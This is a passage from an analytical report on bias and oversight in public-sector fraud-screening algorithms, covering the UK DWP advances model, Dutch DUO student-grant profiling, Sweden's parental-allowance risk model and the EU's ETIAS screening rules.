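| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
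| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The most startling figure, 49, is also the least reliable, because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data. They can usually claim Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from an older benefit. The result for Graham's age group, 55 to 65, is more reliable. The model flagged this group almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its flags on the older group were correct much less often.

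The department considers a result good if the two ratios are both above 1 or both below it. By this standard, the model passed for couples and for people who had reported an illness, but failed for non-UK nationals and for everyone aged 45 and over.

This test does not account for the size of the ratios. The model flagged couples nearly as often as single claimants, but flags on couples were right only about a quarter as often. That is almost as bad as the result for people aged 66 and over, and it suggests that the model should have flagged far fewer couples. The test is arguably too strict for non-UK nationals, since one would hope to see similar hit rates if the model flagged everyone on the same strength of evidence. However, similar hit rates do not prove equal treatment, and non-UK nationals with genuine requests still faced a check more than twice as often.

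### The groups left out

The department tested only one characteristic protected by equality law, age. Universal Credit claimants can answer optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity, but the department analyses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant group has responded. Fewer than 70% of the people flagged by the model had done so. The assessment therefore has no results for race, sex, religion or disability, or for combinations such as older women.

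The threshold is reasonable because people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. But the lack of a reliable figure is not evidence that the model treats men and women alike. Trendall reported that Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

The department compared couples with single claimants, and people who reported an illness with those who did not. It warned against using these categories as substitutes for marital status and disability, because a couple may not be married and an illness may not meet the legal definition of a disability. It also classed nationality as an unprotected characteristic, which is hard to understand because the Equality Act's definition of race includes nationality.

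### Why the department kept the model running

The assessment concluded that concerns of discrimination were "minimal" and that continued use was reasonable and proportionate. The department argued that a person always makes the decision, and that checking everyone's evidence would burden all claimants to catch a few. It also reported that flagged claimants whom employees approved typically received their money one day later than people who faced no fraud check. It promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

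The median delay of one day is modest, even for someone who has run out of money, but half of those claimants may have waited longer, and the figure leaves out people whom employees wrongly refused. Having a person make the decision also does not explain why employees should examine so many more requests from people of Graham's age.

Neil Couling, the official in charge of fraud, offered explanations for the age disparity at a hearing in December 2025 (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said the model picks out pensioners because they cannot normally claim Universal Credit, although those with younger partners can. When an MP pointed out that the disparity began at 45, he replied that pensioners sometimes have much younger partners. That could account for some of the flags, but it fits poorly with the finding that the model flagged couples less often than single people.

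Couling also argued that fraudsters hide among people with protected characteristics, for instance by claiming a disability to get more money. A model that finds them will therefore appear to target disabled people. This is a fair reason not to judge a model by flag rates alone, but the department's figures do not fit his example, because the model flagged people who had reported an illness about a third as often as others. He said he had renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness assessment" because commentators had misunderstood it. The new name could make it easier to overlook unfairness to one group when a model catches fraud efficiently.

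### How the analyses became public

The department began checking the model for bias before its launch. In June 2023 a minister refused to publish the results of the trials because fraudsters could use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. A month later the NAO reported that the pre-launch analysis had found some evidence of bias towards older claimants in some of the models. By July 2024 the department was running a fairness analysis every week, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*.

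Few of these results reached the public. The Public Law Project complained in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the department had told Parliament only that a fairness analysis raised no "immediate concerns". The charity later obtained an 11-page analysis, dated February 2024, under freedom-of-information law. It showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The July 2025 assessment, which covers the following financial year, was the first detailed analysis the department published itself.

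The department has also piloted models for other kinds of fraud, such as failing to declare a partner or earnings from self-employment. Outsiders know about disparities in some of these models because the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal documents, which it described in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*. Couling told the committee that the department would probably deploy the models for undeclared partners and self-employed earnings, then decide whether to expand them.

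Persistence has made a large difference to what requesters receive. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study, examined 51 access requests about the department's fraud tools. Seven were fully successful and 24 partly so. In four cases, the department released documents only after the requester complained to the ICO. Two people who asked for data protection assessments of the advances model received nothing, while two others who complained received heavily redacted documents.

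The study covers only requests made through the website WhatDoTheyKnow, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. But the department clearly treated requesters unequally. If the documents were fit to release after a complaint, it could also have released them to the people who had accepted its first answer.

### What the national auditor can see

NAO staff do not depend on access requests. For the 2025-26 accounts, the department gave them a documented assessment of its controls on Universal Credit, and its officials joined them in workshops on the main causes of loss. The auditors can also report conclusions from confidential documents. The public learned this way in 2023 about bias in the pre-launch analysis, while the minister was still refusing to release the trial results.

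The annual audit, however, mainly checks whether the department spent money as Parliament intended. Overpayments are irregular under this test, as are underpayments caused by an official's mistake. But if the model wrongly flags Graham and he receives the correct advance a day late, the payment is still regular. The audit could therefore find nothing wrong with the spending even if the model wrongly delayed thousands of payments to one group.

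The National Audit Office also examines value for money, so it can look more broadly at how the department uses software. Its *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted one deployed machine-learning model and four in development or testing. The accompanying announcement, *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, estimated that the advances model had saved £4.4 million since May 2022 and highlighted the fairness results.

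The National Audit Office's latest *Report on Accounts* (2026) does not discuss the model or its fairness. In it, Gareth Davies, the head of the office, qualified his opinion on the department's spending because of fraud and error, as he and his predecessors had done for the previous 37 years. Overpayments of Universal Credit had fallen from 9.7% to 8.5% of spending on the benefit. Davies is considering a more lenient threshold than the current 1%, depending partly on whether the department strengthens its controls.

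This gives the department's leaders, who badly want a clean audit opinion, a strong reason to reduce overpayments but no comparable reason to reduce mistaken flags. An auditor could correct the imbalance by reporting both the money saved and the number of people wrongly checked.

Another public body, the IMA, asked a narrower question. This watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain visited the department and saw classified information, according to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). It accepted that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model, and closed the case in August 2026. But a model can flag one nationality more often without using nationality as an input, as the Home Office's marriage tool did. The IMA's published summary does not explain why the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often.

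### What members of Parliament obtained

In 2022 the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending with the NAO's help, recommended an annual report to Parliament on how data analytics affected claimants, according to the Public Law Project's *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust, Commons committee warns*. In its report *The Department for Work & Pensions Annual Report and Accounts 2022–23*, the committee complained that the department had still not disclosed what proportion of claims it analysed with machine learning, or published any assessment of the effects.

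PublicTechnology's *Parliament pushes DWP for info on impact of AI on benefit claims* reported that the department said such information could help fraudsters, and that the committee's chair disputed this. Early in 2025 the committee offered a compromise, asking for the latest fairness results "in confidence if necessary", according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. It received a private briefing that summer. The department also agreed to publish its analysis of bias, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*, and the July 2025 assessment followed.

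Schofield told the Public Accounts Committee that officials had written the previous year's analysis in a way that made it unsuitable for publication, but had written the 2025 version for release. This weakens the department's earlier argument for secrecy, because officials can evidently report disparities without explaining how the model finds fraud, and could have done so from the start.

In a letter after the December hearing, Schofield put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, consistent with the NAO's earlier estimate. The cost of building and running the model remains unknown, and the department did not answer when Trendall asked whether the savings exceeded it. Schofield told the committee that the model was a small, experimental part of a much larger effort. The department wrote to the committee again on 10 July 2026 about its new effectiveness assessment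 (Department for Work and Pensions (2026)), and the committee published the letter on 3 September.

### The national register and the promise to publish later

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a common format in which British public bodies describe their algorithmic tools. The government keeps the completed records in an online register. Since February 2024, government policy, though not yet law, has required central departments to publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with people directly. The team that runs the tool, the senior official responsible for it and the press office must all approve the record first.

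By January 2025 DWP had published no records. When someone then asked for a list of the AI tools it planned to register, the department refused under section 22 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers information that a public body intends to publish. It argued that it needed time to check each record and that early release might mislead people.

On 24 September 2025 the ICO rejected this argument. It accepted that the department intended to publish the records, but a refusal under section 22 must also be reasonable. The department had set no date, planned to release the records piecemeal, and was already using some of the tools. The requester wanted only the tools' names, which needed much less checking than full records. The ICO ordered the department to release the list within 30 days, except for one tool whose record the department had since published.

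Under the ruling, a promise to publish with no set date is a poor reason to withhold basic facts about a tool already in use. Section 22 may still justify a short wait before a fixed publication date, and the ruling does not require any department to complete its records sooner.

The record for the advances model appeared on 16 December 2025, more than three years after the model's launch. The department withheld 17 of the record's fields, saying the details could help criminals. The withheld fields include the model's name, version number and design, and the completeness of its training data. They also include "frequency and scale of usage", where a reader would expect to find how many requests the model scores and flags.

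Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework", because nobody can formally complain about a field withheld from the register. But anyone can make an access request for the same information and complain to the ICO if the department refuses. An annual total of flags would be a good thing to request.

### When an internal review deserves trust

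The random sample is the best feature of the department's review. It would be more useful if the department published the numbers behind the ratios, including how many low-risk requests employees refused.

Reviews should also take place at fixed intervals and be published on dates set in advance. The department promises "regular" assessments, which leaves it free to delay an embarrassing one. Publishing the same measures every year would show whether retraining had reduced the flag rate for people of Graham's age. It would also make it harder for officials to change the test after seeing the results, or to stop testing a characteristic without explanation.

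Oversight is weakest after an assessment finds a problem. According to the register, the official responsible for the model heads the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, the unit that runs it. The department's stated policy is to retrain the model if an assessment finds disparities, but the policy does not mention suspending it. In December 2025, five months after the department published the disparities, Couling told MPs that this work was "ongoing", and the model was still in use.

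A more credible arrangement would set limits beforehand, such as a maximum ratio between the flag rate for a group whose flags are less often right and the rate for other groups. If the model exceeded a limit, an official outside the fraud unit would have the power to suspend it until retraining had brought it back within the limit. Random checks and other fraud controls could continue in the meantime. By the department's figures, the model directly saves at most about £1.7 million a year, so each week of suspension would cost roughly £32,000.

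## Dutch and Swedish benefit checks examined with data from another public body

Britain's benefits department published no results by race for its advances model because too few claimants had reported their ethnicity. The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, did not hold the migration background of the students it investigated. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency had figures on the groups its model selected but refused to release them. Outsiders learned how unequal these two agencies' checks were through another public body in each country, the statistics office in the Netherlands and a supervisory inspectorate in Sweden.

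### How DUO chose students for a home visit

Dutch students can claim a grant for living away from their parents, and some have claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to decide whom to investigate. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the profile as a simple set of rules with three indicators: the type of education, the student's age, and the distance between the student's registered address and the parents' address.

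DUO divided each indicator into bands and gave every band a weight. Vocational students, younger students and students living near their parents scored higher. The scores ran from 0 to 180, and DUO rated anyone with 60 or more as high or very high risk, in effect flagging them. A score of 0 meant the risk was unknown because DUO did not have the parents' address.

Suppose Samira, who is 18 and on a vocational course, rents a room from her aunt 800 metres from her parents' flat. Her age, type of course and distance from her parents all raise her score. An employee then goes through a list of students in her region, in order of score, and picks some for a home visit. The instructions direct employees towards students who live with relatives or close to their parents, so Samira's address counts against her both in the score and in the selection. If she lived in a student house, the instructions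 would exempt her.

*Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, measured this double counting. In 2014, students with the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit.

### Looking for discrimination without data on origin

In June 2023, Dutch journalists reported that lawyers had represented 376 students whom DUO accused of misusing the grant, and that 367 of them had a migration background. Students with lawyers may not be typical of everyone DUO accused. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped the use of the algorithm and commissioned an investigation from the consultancy PwC (DutchNews.nl, 2024). DUO separately hired Algorithm Audit.

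DUO's own files were not enough to confirm the pattern. The profile did not use migration background, and EU data protection law restricts collecting data on ethnicity. This restriction protects people from misuse of such data but also makes indirect discrimination harder to detect. The EU's AI Act may allow an exception for detecting bias, but Holstege and colleagues consider it unclear how that fits with data protection law.

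PwC lacked data on individual students' backgrounds, so it used statistics on the migration background of students in each postcode area. It concluded that DUO had discriminated indirectly, because the indicators and employees' choices led to more checks in areas with many immigrants. But figures for an area cannot show which residents inspectors visited. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) noted that hard figures on students' backgrounds were still missing then, and that earlier findings had relied on surnames and estimates.

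Algorithm Audit could test whether the indicators helped predict misuse. DUO had checked random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, and had found misuse in 3.6% and 3.8% of cases. When it selected students using the profile and manual selection, it found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, much better than random selection. However, the random samples gave too little support for using age or education as indicators, and supported only some of the distance bands.

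The foundation found no sign that DUO had ever tested the profile for unintended bias. In 2019, after a national scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked only whether the profile discriminated directly. The indicators had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court judgments. Yet the foundation found no evidence that members of parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned DUO about possible bias. Publishing the indicators was evidently not enough, because the three criteria looked innocuous and nobody had a reason to ask how often they flagged each group, or the figures to find out.

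### How the statistics office supplied the missing variable

Statistics Netherlands (CBS) already held data on where students and their parents were born. At DUO's request, it linked these data to DUO's records of the checks, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Nto Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a set of notes from education ministry officials to their minister.

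DUO supplied records on everyone who was receiving the grant on 1 February 2014 or 1 February 2019. The records covered each student's education, age band, distance band and risk category, whether an employee had selected the student, what the visit found, and whether the student objected. CBS matched them to its own records and sorted the students into five groups: those born outside Europe, those born in another European country, children of migrants from outside Europe, children of migrants from another European country, and students of Dutch origin. It then counted how many students of each origin were in each category, such as students DUO had rated high risk and selected for a check.

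CBS shared only counts, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups smaller than ten. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), which analyses the results, lists requests for 1,401 groups, including every combination of education, age and distance for the two main populations. CBS delivered the counts on 6 May 2024 and published them two weeks later. Neither DUO nor the foundation learned any individual's origin. Samira would appear only as one of, say, 40 young vocational students who lived within a kilometre of their parents and had a parent from outside Europe.

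This protection limits the auditor, who must choose the tables in advance and cannot follow up a surprising result without another request. The counts did not show, for example, how the risk categories differed by type of education. CBS treats the grandchildren of migrants as having Dutch origin, so the comparison understates the disparity if they too faced extra checks.

### Where the disparity arose

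The counts covered 248,649 students in 2014 and 50,233 in 2019. Most of the 2019 group were vocational students, because the grant had ended for new university students in 2015. The table gives the percentage of students at each stage who had a non-European migration background, meaning they or a parent was born outside Europe. The first figure for 2019 was calculated from the published counts.

| Students | 2014 | 2019 |
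|---|---|---|
| All grant recipients | 22.0% | About 39% |
| Rated high risk by the profile | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Visited at home | 63.2% | 69.1% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 45.5% | 59.1% |
| Visited, misuse found | 86.3% | 75.8% |

In 2014 the profile rated students with a non-European background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Employees then selected them for a visit 6.2 times as often, so most of the disparity arose after the software had produced its scores. Even among students rated high risk, employees chose those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin.

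An audit of the software alone would have missed the problem in 2019. That year the profile rated students with a non-European background as high risk 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin, partly because DUO did not know the parents' address for many students born outside Europe, so their risk was "unknown". The children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories, and employees selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often overall.

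The final choice, made by employees, added most to the disparity, so knowing that a person made it would have been little reassurance. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual employees and thought the instructions might be responsible, for instance because they exempted student houses. Its remit did not include establishing the cause, so this step remains the least well explained.

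The effect of the indicators is clearer. Type of education and distance from parents tended to raise the scores of students with a non-European background. In 2014, these students made up 63.3% of those on the lowest two levels of vocational education, compared with 13.2% at university. Their share was also far higher among students living within a kilometre of their parents than among those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age tended to lower their scores, because they were older on average and the profile gave younger students more points, but this did not offset the other two indicators.

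### What the home visits could not settle

Students with a non-European background were three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found nothing. In 2014, about 1.3% of students with a non-European background had such a visit. But DUO could cite the same counts in its defence, because about 60% of visits to these students found misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to everyone else. In 2019 the rates were closer, at roughly 51% and 32%.

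Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of confirmed cases among these students mostly to excessive checking. That explains why DUO found so many cases, but checking a group more often does not by itself make each visit more likely to find misuse. The ministry's officials considered two other possible explanations, that the outside inspectors were biased or that misuse was more common among these students.

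The random samples are too small to decide between them. At a misuse rate of 3.6%, the 2014 sample contained about 14 cases, far too few to compare groups. The foundation did find that DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, which is mildly reassuring about the objection procedure, but DUO was reviewing its own decisions.

A real difference in misuse alone would not have justified the profile. Under EU law, a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group must pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. DUO would have struggled to show that the profile met this test, because its own random samples did not adequately support two of the three indicators. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) goes further than the government's finding of indirect discrimination and argues that the profiling discriminated on the basis of both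 race and socio-economic status.

### Apology, compensation and random checks

The minister and DUO's director-general apologised on 1 March 2024, before CBS had delivered its counts. In May, officials advised the minister that the distortion appeared stronger than PwC's work had suggested, but that the main conclusion and the apology still stood. The government announced a €61 million compensation plan.

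DUO stopped risk-based checks in July 2023 and now selects students at random, according to the Ministerie van OCW. It exempts vulnerable people, such as residents of care institutions, but no longer exempts student houses. Random checks are less efficient. If misuse is still as rare as in the old samples, about 96 of every 100 visits will be to someone who has done nothing wrong, compared with about 61 of every 100 students selected under the old process. But random checks spread the burden more evenly, and their results could eventually show whether misuse differs between groups.

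### Searching for unfairness without CBS

CBS may not always be available to help, so Holstege and colleagues used the DUO data to test a method that does not need data on origin. Their software divides people into clusters and repeatedly splits the cluster in which a chosen measure varies most. The measure here was whether the profile had rated a student as high risk. They excluded students with an unknown rating, which left 214,599 students from 2014, and set aside a fifth of the data to test whether the differences between clusters were due to chance.

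The software found three clusters, in which the profile had rated 3%, 19% and 50% of students as high risk. Students in the cluster with the highest rate were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. The researchers used the CBS counts to estimate that 41% of them had a non-European background, compared with 10% in the cluster with the lowest rate.

This test is weaker than it may seem because the software built its clusters from education, age and distance, the same three facts that determined the score. It was almost bound to find groups with different flag rates, and anyone who had read DUO's rules could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would be among them. The connection with migration background came from CBS. The method could be more useful for a secret model with dozens of inputs. The researchers present it as a starting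 point for human experts that cannot establish unlawful discrimination on its own.

### The Swedish agency's refusals

Swedish parents who take time off work to look after a sick child can claim temporary parental allowance. The Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to score these claims for risk, and automatically sent the highest-scoring ones to investigators who look for deliberate fraud.

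Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, requested information about the agency's risk scoring in October 2021, and the agency refused. Over the next three years it also declined to say how many people a model had flagged or whether it had trained its models on random samples, arguing that fraudsters could exploit the answers. As an experiment, the reporters asked for information they knew the agency had already published in its annual reports, and the agency replied that it was confidential.

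The reporters, who worked with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, then found a 2018 report by ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency. ISF had concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment", but the agency had rejected this conclusion and questioned the analysis. When the reporters asked ISF for the underlying data, it released the dataset that the agency had refused to give them. Computer Weekly noted that the later tests were possible only because ISF had once requested the data itself. Requesters elsewhere could also ask a supervisory body, which may hold data that an agency will not release.

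### What the inspectorate's data showed

The dataset covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The dataset recorded whether investigators found a mistake in the claim, but not whether the mistake was deliberate. The reporters received five versions, broken down by sex, birth abroad, foreign background, income and education. In Swedish statistics, people have a foreign background if they, or both their parents, were born abroad.

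Lighthouse Reports used the random sample to estimate how many claimants belonged to each demographic group. Men made up 43.94% of the sample, for example, so it estimated that 429,614 of the 977,730 claimants were men. It could then compare how often the model flagged men and women. The sample also gave an estimate of how many people in each group had made no mistake, which is needed to calculate how often the model wrongly flagged them.

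| Group | Comparison group | Ratio of flag rates | Ratio of wrongful flags among people without mistakes | Ratio of hit rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background | Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree | University degree | Over 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median | Income above the median | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

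The evidence is clearest for women. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, but the model flagged them more than 1.5 times as often, and its flags were slightly less likely to be correct for women than for men.

Lighthouse Reports used the random sample to compare each group's share of all mistakes with its share of the people flagged, a measure it calls equal burden. The other three groups, as well as women, made up a larger share of flagged claimants than of claimants with mistakes. This is a reason to doubt that the model was too lenient towards those three groups. An agency that looked only at hit rates could conclude that it was, because flags on those groups were right more often.

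Both results can be true. The model selected only about one claimant in 200, so modest differences in estimated risk could produce large differences in who ranked high enough to be selected. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much an investigation harms someone who has made no mistake. Lighthouse Reports describes parents left without money for essentials.

### A fairness test that was hard to fail

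After ISF's criticism, the Social Insurance Agency designed its own fairness test, which the reporters obtained through an access request. The first step compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people selected by the model. The model fails if the share doubles or halves, or changes by more than 30 percentage points. The agency runs the second step only if the model fails the first. This step compares the group's share of selected claimants with its share of correct flags and allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. If the model fails both steps, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use it anyway.

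The first step allows very large disparities. Men's share of the selected claimants could fall from 44% to just over 22%, and women's could rise to almost 78%, without a failure. The test is also easier to pass for a large group than for a small one. A model that flags a group 2.5 times as often as everyone else will double that group's share only if the group makes up less than a sixth of all claimants.

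When Lighthouse Reports applied the test to the 2017 data, only the comparison by education failed the first step, and that comparison passed the second. The agency would therefore have had no reason to adjust the model. The agency confirmed that it used the test but would not disclose the results or how often it had run the test.

### The agency's defence

The agency did not dispute the reporters' findings or the design of their analysis. It argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It also said its models were more accurate than random selection. When the reporters asked why it needed an equal-treatment test if an investigation was not a disadvantage, it replied only that the test was "appropriate".

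The agency's case for secrecy was no stronger, since ISF had already published similar results and the agency did not explain how disclosing newer ones would help anyone cheat.

The Swedish agency also justified its secrecy by the scale of fraud. It estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor a year in temporary parental allowance, including 800 million to people who had cheated deliberately. But this estimate came from a random sample in which caseworkers had not examined whether mistakes were intentional. Instead, the agency counted a claim as fraudulent if it contained at least two wrongly paid days. Nearly a quarter of claims with mistakes met that definition, but just over 6% would have met a threshold of four days.

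Court outcomes are another reason for caution. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. In 2023 prosecutors reported outcomes for 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Deliberate fraud is hard to prove, so these figures probably miss some of it. Still, a model can have a respectable hit rate for mistakes and a poor one for fraud, and the difference matters to the people it sends to fraud investigators.

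### An inquiry that ended without a ruling

The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry on 19 June 2025. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cited the article Lighthouse Reports published in November 2024. IMY asked whether the agency used AI to select claims, when it had begun, whose data it processed and whether it had assessed the risks to privacy. Unlike the reporters, IMY could require the agency to answer.

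The agency replied on 5 September that it had used a machine-learning risk profile but had taken it out of use just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), dated 18 November, closed the case because the processing IMY meant to examine had stopped. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* described the withdrawal as following IMY's intervention. The timing supports this, although IMY's decision does not give the agency's reason.

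This was a good result for future claimants, but IMY did not rule on whether the model had been lawful, so parents whom the model wrongly selected cannot rely on such a finding if they seek redress. The decision also does not forbid a similar model. Försäkringskassan's March 2026 report to the government, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, says that working with data and AI improves the early identification of risks.

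### What each kind of data could prove

| | Netherlands | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Public since 2012 | Secret |
| Flags and results | Held by DUO | Held by the Social Insurance Agency, with 2017 data at ISF |
| Data on groups | Held by CBS | In ISF's dataset |
| Random checks | 387 and 293 students | 1,047 claimants |
| Strongest finding | Which indicators and which step increased the disparity | Which groups the model flagged more often than their mistakes warranted |
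| Main question left open | Whether misuse differed by origin | Why the model favoured some groups |

The Dutch analysts could follow students through every step because DUO had kept each student's score, the employee's choice and the result, which is much of what a central log would contain. The reporters in Sweden had data only on the people the agency investigated. They could not see how the model worked, or look for bias against women with a foreign background, because they could not combine the five versions of the data.

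They had the advantage of a larger random sample and more frequent mistakes. In the sample behind the agency's fraud estimate, 20.2% of claims contained an error. At that rate, 1,047 random checks would uncover about 210 mistakes, compared with the 14 or so cases of misuse in the Dutch sample of 2014. An agency that expects to find little wrongdoing needs far more random checks before it can draw conclusions about differences between groups.

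The two delays had different causes. DUO's profile scored more than 350,000 students over 11 years before journalists raised concerns. CBS delivered its counts less than a year later, and could presumably have produced similar ones in 2014 if someone had asked. In Sweden, ISF did ask, and reported the problem the year after the investigations in its data. The agency disagreed and kept using machine learning until the summer of 2025, about seven years after the warning. Others eventually used ISF's data to make the case again.

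In *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, the Dutch members of parliament Six Dijkstra and Kathmann propose requiring both a qualitative and a quantitative test of every algorithm the government uses for risk profiling. Under such a law, flag rates could be compared before any newspaper story appeared.

Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen (2026), examined how seven authorities, including the Social Insurance Agency, guard against ethnic discrimination in their decisions. It found that the state's work was ineffective and mostly reactive, with the main weakness in how authorities map risks beforehand. In its reply, the Swedish government (Regeringen) agreed that discrimination could go undetected as a result. It noted that uncertainty about permitted methods partly held authorities back, and instructed the equality ombudsman to support them. The Dutch linkage is an obvious method for the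 ombudsman to consider, because the authority running the checks never has to learn anyone's origin.

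## European Union travel screening: secret indicators, required logs and review boards

The Dutch and Swedish disparities came to light years after the checks had begun, through data that another public body happened to hold. The EU has tried to set up oversight in advance for the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which will screen visitors who do not need a visa. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) requires logs, annual statistics and two review boards. It does not require anyone to publish the indicators, which are stored in a central system that only authorised staff can access.

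### A system that has yet to start

ETIAS has not yet screened anyone. The EU removed the planned start date, the last quarter of 2026, from the official ETIAS website, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*. In July the European Commission said only that it would set a date once all the conditions were in place, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*. A Euronews article the following month was headlined *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026). The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has since told member states to expect a launch in 2027, according to the Serbian outlet Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!*, but there is still no exact date.

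Applying will be optional for the first six months after the launch, and the Commission can extend this period to 18 months. A grace period of six to 12 months follows, during which border guards must let travellers in once without an authorisation if they meet the other entry conditions. Full enforcement could therefore begin 12 to 30 months after the launch.

People who expect a refusal have little reason to apply while applying is optional, so the first statistics may show a flag rate well below the later one.

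### Where the indicators come from

Suppose Marko, a 24-year-old barman from Serbia, wants to spend a week in Vienna. He fills in an online form that asks for details including his nationality, address, education and occupation. The system compares his answers with EU and Interpol databases and with a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or other serious crime. It also applies the "screening rules", which compare his details with a set of risk indicators.

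The EU creates an indicator in three steps. The European Commission first defines, in general terms, the risks of illegal immigration, security threats and epidemics. It bases these definitions on statistics about overstaying and refusals, information from member states and reports of disease outbreaks. The Commission says this analysis should produce sets of characteristics that describe the groups of travellers associated with each risk. It then specifies the risks in a second legal act and must review them at least every six months. Finally, the ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, turns the specified risks into indicators.

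The EU's Entry/Exit System records when visitors arrive and leave, so its statistics can show that a group overstays unusually often. The Commission may also use high rates of refused travel authorisations, but these are weaker evidence because an indicator can help to cause the refusals that are then used to justify keeping it.

Chapter V of the regulation, *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist*, allows an indicator to combine only age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and job group. An indicator may not be based on sex or age alone, and may never be based on information that reveals race, ethnic or social origin, religion, disability, sexual orientation or several other characteristics.

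These limits still allow a wide range of indicators. Neither the list of forbidden grounds nor the regulation's general ban on discrimination mentions nationality, and nothing in the chapter clearly rules out an indicator based on nationality alone. An indicator that uses city of residence is harder to reconcile with the ban. If most people in Marko's city belong to an ethnic minority, an indicator that combines the city with his age and job would single out that minority without mentioning it. It is debatable whether such an indicator reveals ethnic origin in the legal sense, and nobody can assess this without seeing the indicator or its results.

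### What happens after a match

If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation automatically. Under the regulation, any match is a "hit", even if the suspicion later proves groundless, so the number of hits is the number of flags and doesn't show what share of them were justified.

The Central Unit has 12 hours to verify a match. If the system has confused Marko with a namesake in a police database, staff delete the false hit and he gets his authorisation. The check is much less useful when the match is to a risk indicator. Staff can confirm that Marko is a 24-year-old barman from the city it specifies, but this doesn't show whether young barmen from there are a risk.

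His application then goes to the national unit of the country where he plans to stay first, in this case Austria. The official there can see the match, as Nadia's visa officer could. The law requires the official to assess the application individually and forbids deciding automatically on the basis of an indicator. The official must usually decide within 96 hours of the application.

But the official needs evidence specific to Marko to assess him individually, and the form provides little. Unless she asks him for documents or, as a last resort, invites him to an interview, much of what she knows about him is the same information that triggered the flag.

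This stage is unusually well recorded. The system automatically adds to Marko's file the date and time of each operation, the data linked to the match and the official's identity. The official must also record her assessment and her reasons, whether she issues or refuses the authorisation. By contrast, officials using the Home Office's IPIC tool must give a reason only when they reject its recommendation.

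### The logs and who can read them

Besides the individual files, eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large databases, must keep logs of every data-processing operation in ETIAS. Under Article 69 of the regulation, these logs include the matches the automated check produced and the outcome of the Central Unit's verification. A false hit that staff delete from Marko's file should therefore still appear in the logs.

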